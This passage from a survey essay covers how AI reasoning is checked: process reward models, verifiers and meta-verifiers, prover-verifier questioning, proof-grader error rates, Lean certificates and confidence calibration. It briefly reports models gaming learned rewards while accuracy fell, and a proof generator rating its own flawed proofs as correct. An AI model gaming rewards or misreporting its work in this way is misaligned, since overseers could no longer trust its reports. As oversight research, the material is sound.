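If the scorer approved only 10% of the wrong solutions, the limit would be 20/28, or 71%. A scorer that rejected all of the wrong solutions and half of the right ones would have no such limit, because with enough candidates it would approve a right one. Real scorers give graded scores and can do better than this calculation suggests if their highest scores are reliable.

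### Scores outside mathematics

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics problems, and they do much worse on other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions in nine fields: physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, and deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mixed logic. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. The scoring follows ProcessBench, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column of the table covers solutions whose first error was a false background fact, such as a wrong half-life, and gives the share in which the model approved every step up to and including that error.

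| Model | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben average F1 | Knowledge errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step scorer) | 78.3 | 37.4 | 72.5% |
| Universal-PRM-7B (step scorer) | 77.8 | 28.7 | 54.1% |
| VersaPRM (step scorer) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 72.7 | 50.1 | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 79.8 | 55.4 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning off | 83.4 | 63.8 | 32.9% |

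The best specialised scorer lost 41 points between the two tests. Part of this drop is probably due to the length of the solutions, since LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps and ProcessBench solutions 7.1, so an LSR-Ben error could be in more places. But the three general models were tested on the same longer solutions and lost only 20 to 24 points. Narrow training better explains the rest of the specialised scorer's drop. Results from VersaPRM, which was trained on more than mathematics, support this explanation. It scored far below the 72-billion-parameter scorer on ProcessBench but beat it in biology, by 44.3 to 33.6, despite being about a ninth of its size.

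Averages also hide large differences between fields. GPT-5.5 scored 60.6 on mixed logic and 61.1 on inductive logic but only 35.2 on deductive logic. Turning on its reasoning raised its average across the nine fields from 50.1 to 58.9. Its low rate of missed knowledge errors overstates its accuracy, because in another 34.3% of the solutions with such errors it marked a correct earlier step as wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that, in general, specialised scorers tend to overlook errors, while general models tend to report errors that aren't there.

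### Learning without step labels

Several groups have tried to score steps without using any step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that labels from continuations reflect what happens after a step, which makes the actual error hard to find. Their model learns from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. At each point in a solution, it estimates the probability that an error has already occurred. Training combines these estimates into one probability that the whole solution is wrong and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong.

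When Jia and colleagues combined the step estimates by taking the highest, the model learned to give meaningful values only at the last step, where its input included the whole solution. They switched to a weighted average in which higher estimates count for more, and report that it locates errors better than earlier methods that learn from final answers. The method still treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. In Yeadon's physics collection, about 16% of the right answers came with a false step, and training on such solutions would teach the model to rate those steps as correct.

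Gadetsky and colleagues also use no reference answers. They insert a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after a possible first error, then measure the probability that an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B, assigns to those signs. They do this for several solutions together and train a scorer to choose the most probable error positions. The scorer located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging solutions one at a time. It was also competitive with several scorers trained on human labels when choosing among eight candidate solutions.

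The method's scores measure how well a step fits what Qwen2.5-14B learned in training. They are informative when what the model learned about the subject is correct. But if it learned the wrong half-life for fluorine-18, the method has no source for the right one.

Formal tools can label reasoning steps without relying on anyone's opinion. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a separate inference and checks it with Z3, an automated reasoning program. These labels come close to measuring whether a step is valid, but they cover only steps that someone can translate into formal logic. A valid step can also still produce a wrong result, as when a calculation correctly applies a wrong half-life.

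### Does the text show which steps mattered?

A score based on continuations estimates the chance of success after a step. Subtracting the score before the step estimates how much the step changed that chance. If seven of eight continuations from just before the false step about the car's speed reached the right answer, and three of eight from just after it did, the change is 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.5. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the step's advantage. A sharp drop is better evidence of a mistake than a low score is, because a low score can also mean that the problem is hard.

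Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals this change. They resumed small models' solutions 50 times from each step and measured how often the model reached its original final answer, correct or not. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and its chance of reaching that answer did not change. Later it wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have misplaced one point. This uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

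In the main test, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps from the text, and measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader would score below 1 because the labels are estimates from sampling, so they calculated a realistic ceiling between about 0.5 and 0.65.

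The best prompted model scored about a ninth of the ceiling on familiar problem sets. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right answers. Some of their success on solutions with wrong answers may be superficial, because the step that changes the outcome in those solutions is often the one that states the answer. All the judges did worse when the researchers measured importance by the chance of reaching the *right* answer, which is the basis for labels from continuations.

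A model's activations seem to contain information about which reasoning steps are important. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used a different test, which counts a step as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. Ranking steps by activations found smaller sets of steps that were enough to reach the correct answer than having a language model read the text and rank them.

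A step's importance also doesn't show whether the step is true or logically necessary. Du and colleagues describe a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. The step that works out one part of the expression is necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. A false aside that the model never uses also has zero advantage. Finding the important steps would therefore help a reader decide what to check first, but the reader would still have to check them.

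The same measurements show that labels from continuations can distinguish little between steps on easy problems. In 61% of its solutions, the smallest model in the study, with its reasoning mode on, had a better than even chance of reaching the right answer from every step. At those odds, eight continuations from a step would all fail less than 0.4% of the time, so almost every step in those solutions would get a hard label of 1, regardless of its content.

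### Why training usually rewards the answer

Developers could also use step scores as rewards when training a model to reason. Lightman and colleagues argued that this would be safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Prominent training recipes reward the outcome instead. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, cite DeepSeek-R1, which learned from rewards that a program could verify. Checking the final answer takes little compute, and a model can't pass the check by sounding convincing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so using one again gives the model a chance to game the reward, which checkable answers had removed.

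Reinforcement learning magnifies a scorer's mistakes. In the standard formula that Agrawal and colleagues analyse, ideal training multiplies the probability of each step by e^(r/β), where r is the step's score and β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the scorer rates a false step 0.2 too high, that step becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as it would be with an accurate score. Zhang and colleagues observed this in experiments with existing scorers, where rewards kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell.

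A process reward model can also become less useful as the model it helped to train improves. In *Math-Shepherd*, the reward model chose correct solutions to 37.3% of competition problems before the solving model was trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After that training, the reward model reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* concludes that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

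Zhang and colleagues try to make step rewards harder to exploit by tying them to the outcome. Each step's reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that it keeps the solution on course, given that the earlier steps did. The rewards therefore add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of a right answer. For example, steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 get rewards of about −0.05, −0.11, −1.61 and −0.11, which total about −1.87, the logarithm of about 0.15. A model can't raise its total by adding harmless steps, because no step's reward can be above zero. The estimates still come from a learned scorer, trained in this case on the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

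Step rewards help in some settings. A small mathematics model trained with the scorer that Gadetsky and colleagues built without labels had 4% higher accuracy than one rewarded for right answers. Gaming still occurred, but it was rarer and milder than with a scorer trained on human labels. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K. It reached 63.7% accuracy when they rewarded each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution, and 53.8% when they rewarded only the answer. A model this weak seldom reaches the right answer, so a reward for partial progress gives it more to learn from.

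The step rewards in that experiment did not come from a learned scorer, and they improved the answers without making the reasoning sounder. After training on step rewards alone, the model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its traces were valid, compared with 40% after training on answers and 56% before any training. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward kept most of the accuracy, at 61.1%, and produced valid traces 60% of the time. These percentages are uncertain with only 45 questions, but they contradict the claim in the paper's summary that step rewards lead to more valid reasoning.

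### Whose knowledge is in the labels?

A step score can't be more informative than the labels used to train the scorer, except where the scorer generalises beyond them. Each labelling method has its own requirements, and the meaning of a high score depends on which method was used.

| Source of the label | What it requires | What a high label means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | People who can judge the step | The annotators found no mistake |
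| Sampled continuations | A reference answer and a capable completer | The completer can still reach the reference answer |
| Final answers only | A reference answer | The step fits solutions that end correctly |
| A language model's own probabilities | A model that knows the subject | The step agrees with what the model learned |
| Formal tools | A formal version of the step | The step follows from its premises |

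Even on school mathematics, annotators had help. Uesato and colleagues showed them a full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution but supplied the final answer, because the answer could help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. On a problem that nobody has solved, neither aid exists, and nobody can make labels from continuations or final answers.

Some labelling rules also penalise steps that the labeller can't easily check. Lightman and colleagues asked for a negative label unless a step contained only computations that were easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) states more directly that a step counts as "BAD" if it takes extensive effort to check, even if it is true. This is sensible for teaching a model to write solutions that people can follow. But a correct step in research mathematics or physics may take a specialist days to check, and a scorer trained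 under such a rule would learn to mark it down.

Labels written by models have a related weakness. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that search for documents before answering, and compares one language model's step labels with a stronger model's. Agreement was high on whether an answer was right (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance) but close to chance on whether a reasoning step added useful information (0.12). Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is rough.

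A judge can also learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their reasons with those of human experts. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 noticed that one response broke the limit and chose the other. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but because the response used emoji and its heading included the words "Under 100 Characters". Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Wang and colleagues conclude that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, but it is unclear who would annotate work that only a few people understand.

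Test sets can hide this problem. Sun and colleagues recruited annotators with bachelor's degrees and let them skip any solution beyond their knowledge. The researchers discarded about 15% of the material, either because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong final answer. These are reasonable ways to get reliable labels, but they remove some of the solutions where a reader would most want help.

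Developers could train a scorer on problems that people can judge and hope that it generalises to problems that people can't. Lightman's scorer carried over from competition problems to physics and chemistry exams, but these are at school level and come with answer keys. The scorers in LSR-Ben mostly failed to carry over from mathematics to university-level science. On average, the four best scorers were more likely to miss false statements of background knowledge than any other kind of error, and training on mathematics would not have taught them the facts needed to catch these.

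## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

People can't label a problem with the correct answer when it is too hard for them to solve. An overseer could still check a model's answer if checking took less ability than solving, just as a Sudoku player who can't solve a hard puzzle can tell whether a finished grid is right. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is large for some tasks and close to zero for others.

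### Where checking is cheap

A reader can check a finished Sudoku by confirming that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The rows, columns and boxes take 27 short checks, however long the puzzle took to solve. Similarly, one multiplication was enough to confirm the factors of 8,051.

How much easier an answer is to check than to find can depend on the answer as well as the task. No single multiplication shows that 8,053 is prime. A reader who knows only trial division has to try all 24 primes up to 89, repeating all the solver's work.

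Code is easy to check if the tests are complete, because a computer can run them without anyone reading the program. But complete tests are rare. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so ordinary tests cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Checking a recalled fact, such as the half-life of fluorine-18, is no easier than finding it, because a reader who doesn't know the figure has to look it up either way. A patient's diagnosis can't be looked up in a reference table, so a second doctor has to weigh the same symptoms and alternatives as the first, and may need a new test to decide between them.

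A long informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, also takes a lot of work to check, even if each step is easy to follow. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false intermediate claim can make the whole argument unsound even though every later step is locally valid and the text shows no obvious sign of the error. The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, needed at least two specialist referees for each of the 39 solutions in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

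### Verifiers that write a critique first

The kind of reward model described in the last section usually returns only a number. A generative verifier writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. This lets it use more computation on a harder proof, and lets someone else check its reasons.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of this kind to score competition proofs without reference solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier listed the faults it found in each proof, then scored it. Its reward was one minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score, so if it gave 0.5 to a proof they had scored 0, it received a reward of 0.5.

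Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof as 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the ratings partly measure how well it learned to do that.

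They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, when this generator had to write and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed the reward so that the proof counted for 0.76 and the generator's own assessment for 0.24. A generator that wrote a fatally flawed proof then earned 0.24 if it accurately described the flaw and nothing if it rated the proof perfect.

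Experts marked the system's proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. During its search, the system stopped working on a problem once a proof had passed 64 separate checks, and every problem it fully solved had such a proof. A trained verifier can therefore be reliable enough to guide a search for competition-level proofs without a reference solution.

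The method is riskier on harder material. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no confirmed fault. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts. But if the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, proofs containing it will be labelled correct, and the next round of training will reinforce that failure.

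Later systems use the same division of labour. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, in which a generator, a verifier and a reviser take turns working on research-level problems. Kong and colleagues' verifier for university-level proofs, discussed earlier, rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when it was rewarded only for its verdict, and 72.1% when the reward also depended on the quality of its critique.

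In Kong's results, requiring a proof to pass all eight of eight checks raised the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected from 77.0% to just 85.0%. If the eight checks had made their mistakes independently, all eight would have missed an invalid proof only about once in 100,000 times. This verifier evidently misses some errors nearly every time, and more runs of the same model will not find them.

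Critiques can also help a model while it is still reasoning. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) studies questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. It trains a model with 8 billion parameters to compare each reasoning step with the passages, diagnose any unsupported step and suggest a correction. This method raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. When the models that wrote the steps checked their own work, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Kwon and colleagues had first removed the 3% to 14% of questions for which they could find no fully supported chain of steps, so the result applies to questions selected to be checkable.

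A verifier can also focus on the points where several traces disagree. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled three traces for each question and asked a separate model to settle specific conflicts between them, without telling it the candidate answers. In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and 60 more leave. One trace counted 30 + 60 = 90 bees still outside, while another counted (30 − 15) + 60 = 75. The verifier worked out the number itself and also got 75.

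Such corrections were rare. On 4,868 questions, the method corrected 63 of one model's wrong answers but made 29 of its right answers wrong. For a second model, it corrected 38 and made seven wrong. The net gain for each model was less than 1% of the questions.

### What a step checker can guarantee

A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts a false step and a completeness error when it rejects a true one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) argues that soundness errors usually do more damage. A system builds on a false step after accepting it, but if it rejects a true step, it can often just ask for another.

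Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a weak generator has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect checker reviews each step and the generator can try each one up to 20 times, its chance of getting a given step right is 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988, and its chance of getting all ten right is about 0.89. If the checker instead accepts 5% of wrong steps, an accepted step has a 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83% chance of being right, and about 16% of finished solutions have all ten steps right.

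In the theory, the checker sees the problem and the steps so far, and answers yes if the last step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, which it assumes are correct. It runs on the first step, then the first two, and so on, until it finds the earliest error. After each trace, an expert tells the checker where the first false step was, and the checker learns from this. Balcan and colleagues work out the lowest limit on total mistakes that a checker can guarantee while it learns, given a cap on how many may be soundness errors. The guarantee holds for traces in any order, even if the generator changes its behaviour in response to the checker.

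With a limit of zero soundness errors, the checker never accepts a false step, but it may reject many correct ones. If steps come in 1,024 kinds and the expert rejects exactly one of them, this checker has to reject each kind the first time it appears, which can mean 1,023 false alarms, or completeness errors. A checker allowed a single soundness error can accept everything until the expert corrects it once, and then never errs again. Balcan and colleagues prove that allowing one extra soundness error can prevent an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

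These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Someone must be able to judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone, and the expert's judgements must match a rule the checker can learn. The checker then learns to agree with the expert, even where the expert is wrong. Under the theory, training a useful checker also requires the expert or a set of correct solutions to each training problem.

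Valid steps may also make no progress towards an answer. A trace that proves a series of true but irrelevant facts would pass every check, and Balcan and colleagues note that certifying progress needs further assumptions.

### A prover and a verifier on expert questions

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests whether questioning can make up for a verifier's lack of knowledge. One model, the prover, gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the case, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The prover must then defend that claim or change its answer, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. The verifier sees the prover's stated case but not its private reasoning. If the verifier accepts an answer that the prover never changed, the answer joins a high-confidence group.

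With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the high-confidence group contained 52% of the answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Field | Questions | Right, high-confidence group | Right, other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Mathematics | 89 | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Humanities and social science | 79 | 61.9% | 37.8% |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 68.6% | 32.3% |
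| Other | 44 | 52.9% | 18.5% |
| Physics | 37 | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Chemistry | 26 | 77.8% | 29.4% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 513 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The verdict is informative, since answers in the high-confidence group were nearly twice as likely to be right, but two in five of them were still wrong. The difference in accuracy was large in mathematics, where a verifier can work through an argument, and much smaller in biology and medicine, where more may depend on recalled facts.

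In engineering, the order reversed, with 5 of 16 answers right in the high-confidence group and 5 of 9 right outside it. If the verdicts had been unrelated to correctness, a reversal at least this large would still have occurred about 22% of the time, so these 25 questions are weak evidence of a special problem with engineering.

A weaker pair of models gives better evidence that a verdict can mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 15.2% of the high-confidence answers to the exam were right, compared with about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge an answer only when it knew something about the subject, and accepted answers it could not evaluate. Those answers tended to be to the hardest questions, which the prover most often got wrong.

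The same two models did well on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The high-confidence group contained 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. So a smaller model can usefully check a larger one on questions within its ability. Sedoc and colleagues explain that a verifier can catch a wrong sign or an invalid step without having the answer, but it needs relevant knowledge to catch a false belief stated confidently.

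A simpler method did at least as well on that test. The researchers had Sonnet answer each question eight times and kept only the answers on which all eight attempts agreed. These covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time, though this method took eight calls to the model instead of about three. Both methods were confident on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of the answers to those were correct.

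A verifier can also be poor even when most of the answers it accepts are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 97.3% of the GPQA answers that a smaller model, Flash-Lite, accepted. But it was also right on 90.7% of the answers Flash-Lite rejected, so most of those rejections were completeness errors, meaning rejections of correct answers.

Another system, *Theoria* (2026), reached higher precision on a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It either certifies an answer or declines to. It certified 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of those (91.4%) matched the reference. Sedoc's study used different models and questions, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

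### How often graders accept false proofs

A proof usually has no short final answer to compare with a reference, so a grader has to judge the argument. The most important figure for an overseer is the false-acceptance rate, the share of invalid proofs that the grader passes. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 888 proofs and found false-acceptance rates from 26% to 62%.

How much a user should trust an accepted proof also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are valid. The last two columns below apply Kong's rates to a case where half the proofs are valid and to one where only a tenth are, as might happen when a model attempts problems near the limit of its ability.

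| Grader | False-acceptance rate | Accepted proofs that are invalid, if half are valid | Accepted proofs that are invalid, if a tenth are valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 25% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 29% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 33% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 35% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 39% | 85% |

In the harder case, even the strictest grader in the table would approve three invalid proofs for every valid one. At the 15% rate of Kong's specially trained verifier, 63% of the proofs accepted in that case would be invalid. The real figures may be lower, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were difficult to judge.

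A model can also accept proofs with faults that it rarely makes in its own. Of the 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote, only two failed for structural reasons, such as an incomplete argument. But 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a grader had such faults.

Fluent writing seems to be part of what makes checking hard. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared models' marks with experts' marks on a scale of 0 to 7. A grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave the weakest proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs that were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error. Graders can also be too harsh. One marked down a correct proof because the model that wrote it had first tried a different approach that failed.

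Experts still agree with each other more closely than models agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 United States olympiad to produce 48 solutions for grading. Two experts gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models agreed that closely with the experts' marks.

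Tests on research mathematics are much smaller. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored the severity of faults in proofs from machine-learning papers. It gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one with probability 0.81, but the test had only 17 flawed proofs and 13 sound ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a benchmark from 16 refereed First Proof solutions, but 13 of them were flawed, so a grader that rejected every solution would be right 81% of the time.

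Making graders stricter doesn't always make them more accurate. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), an AI-assisted grading process for research-level problems accepted fewer incorrect prose proofs but rejected more correct ones, and overall agreement did not improve. For solutions written as computer code, both kinds of error fell across the models as a group.

### Proofs that a computer checks

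A formal proof checker removes the need to judge an argument by reading it. In Lean, the most widely used of these programs in recent AI work, someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small central program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, and how well the proof is written makes no difference.

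Checking a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, or how. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Readers therefore had almost no reasoning traces, but 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, which anyone can run.

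Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, and any number divided by zero as 0. A statement that looks familiar may therefore mean something different, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) reports a mistake of this kind. The problem was to solve 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), that is, to find every whole number x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant formalised and proved that every solution has this form, but left out the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. Lean could not detect the omission because it checks a proof only against the formalised statement, not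 against the original problem.

Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in frontier mathematics. According to the repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without a formal proof could have problems.

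### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

One of OpenAI's results from the following month shows how a certificate helps a reader. It concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has three dimensions and six flat sides, called facets. Its opposite corners are three edges apart, so its diameter is 3.

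In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of facets and d the number of dimensions. For the cube, both the diameter and n − d are 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d. The mathematician Gil Kalai had made this conjecture the subject of a public collaboration, also in 2010. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's paper of 24 November 2026 disproves it.

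Huiberts, who explains the result to other optimisation researchers in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Someone who believed a prose proof without reading it would be trusting the model that wrote it, whereas Huiberts was trusting Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, and the formal statement of the result.

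Certificates matter more for this result than they did for the earlier one. In *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) confirmed a counterexample by Santos and colleagues by using another proof checker, Coq, to compute its corners, edges and diameter. Nobody can do that with the new polytopes, so the only way to check the claim is to check the argument. The smallest of them has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI model.

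People still have to check which statement the certificate proves. The formal statement should be that for *every* polynomial, some polytope has a diameter larger than the polynomial allows. If it covered only *some* polynomial, a cube would be enough to prove it, because the constant 0 is a polynomial and the cube's diameter is 3. The definitions of polytope, facet and diameter need the same care. But a specialist can read the statement and its definitions far more quickly than the full paper, which is 57 pages long according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

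People also have to work out what the result means in practice. The simplex method is a standard way of solving optimisation problems, and its textbook form moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof means that this form can't always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts thinks the practical effect is limited because real programs don't follow the textbook form. For example, they slightly alter the problem's numbers, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version that does this runs in polynomial time.

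## Do signs of doubt in a trace predict mistakes?

Most answers come without a certificate that a computer can check, but a trace can help a reader estimate the chance of a mistake. When a model's answer is wrong, its trace tends to be longer and show more hesitation, and the model tends to spread its probability over more alternatives. Simple classifiers can detect these signs without knowledge of the subject, and several reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on mathematics problems. This is the strongest qualification to the claim that a trace doesn't show whether the decision is correct.

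### Calibration and selective answering

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

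A system can also use confidence for selective answering, where it gives only the answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and leaves the other questions to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Selective answering works well if confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse.

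Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right and four wrong.

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 99% for all | 90% for all | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | 0 | 0.71 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user choose between its answers. Model B is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet a confidence threshold of 95% accepts all six right answers and none of the wrong ones, giving 60% coverage and zero risk. The user needs other questions with known answers to find that threshold. Model C is calibrated and ranks answers moderately well. A threshold of 80% accepts five of its answers, one of them wrong, giving 50% coverage and 20% risk.

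Luo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often leaves models overconfident when it rewards only right answers. An existing remedy subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so a wrong answer reduces the reward by 0.81 at 90% confidence but by 0.04 at 20%. Luo and colleagues instead base the reward on how answers rank by confidence. In a batch of ten, a wrong answer reduces the reward by 2.93 if it has the highest confidence and by 0.10 if it has the lowest, and a right answer increases it by the same amounts. They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with either of the other rewards.

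### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Researchers disagree about how reliable that score is. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that found that modern reasoning models' stated confidence is well calibrated. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which ordinary chat models often gave high scores to wrong answers. Both findings can be true because calibration depends on the model and how its developers trained it.

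A different model can also supply the score. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked each monitor for the probability that a solution contained an error. When the monitors did not have the reference answer, Fable 5's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.901 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had an AUROC of 0.816. The three weakest monitors had AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.536, close to chance. The score's usefulness therefore depends on which model produces it.

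### Hedging, backtracking and length

Reasoning models routinely write words like "Wait" and "Hmm", so these words don't necessarily mean that the model has noticed a problem. Cheng and colleagues collected about 9,400 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters, and marked each sentence in which the model arrived at an answer and could have stopped. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model reached five to nine times on average. When a model stated an answer before the end of a trace, the next word signaled backtracking at least half the time.

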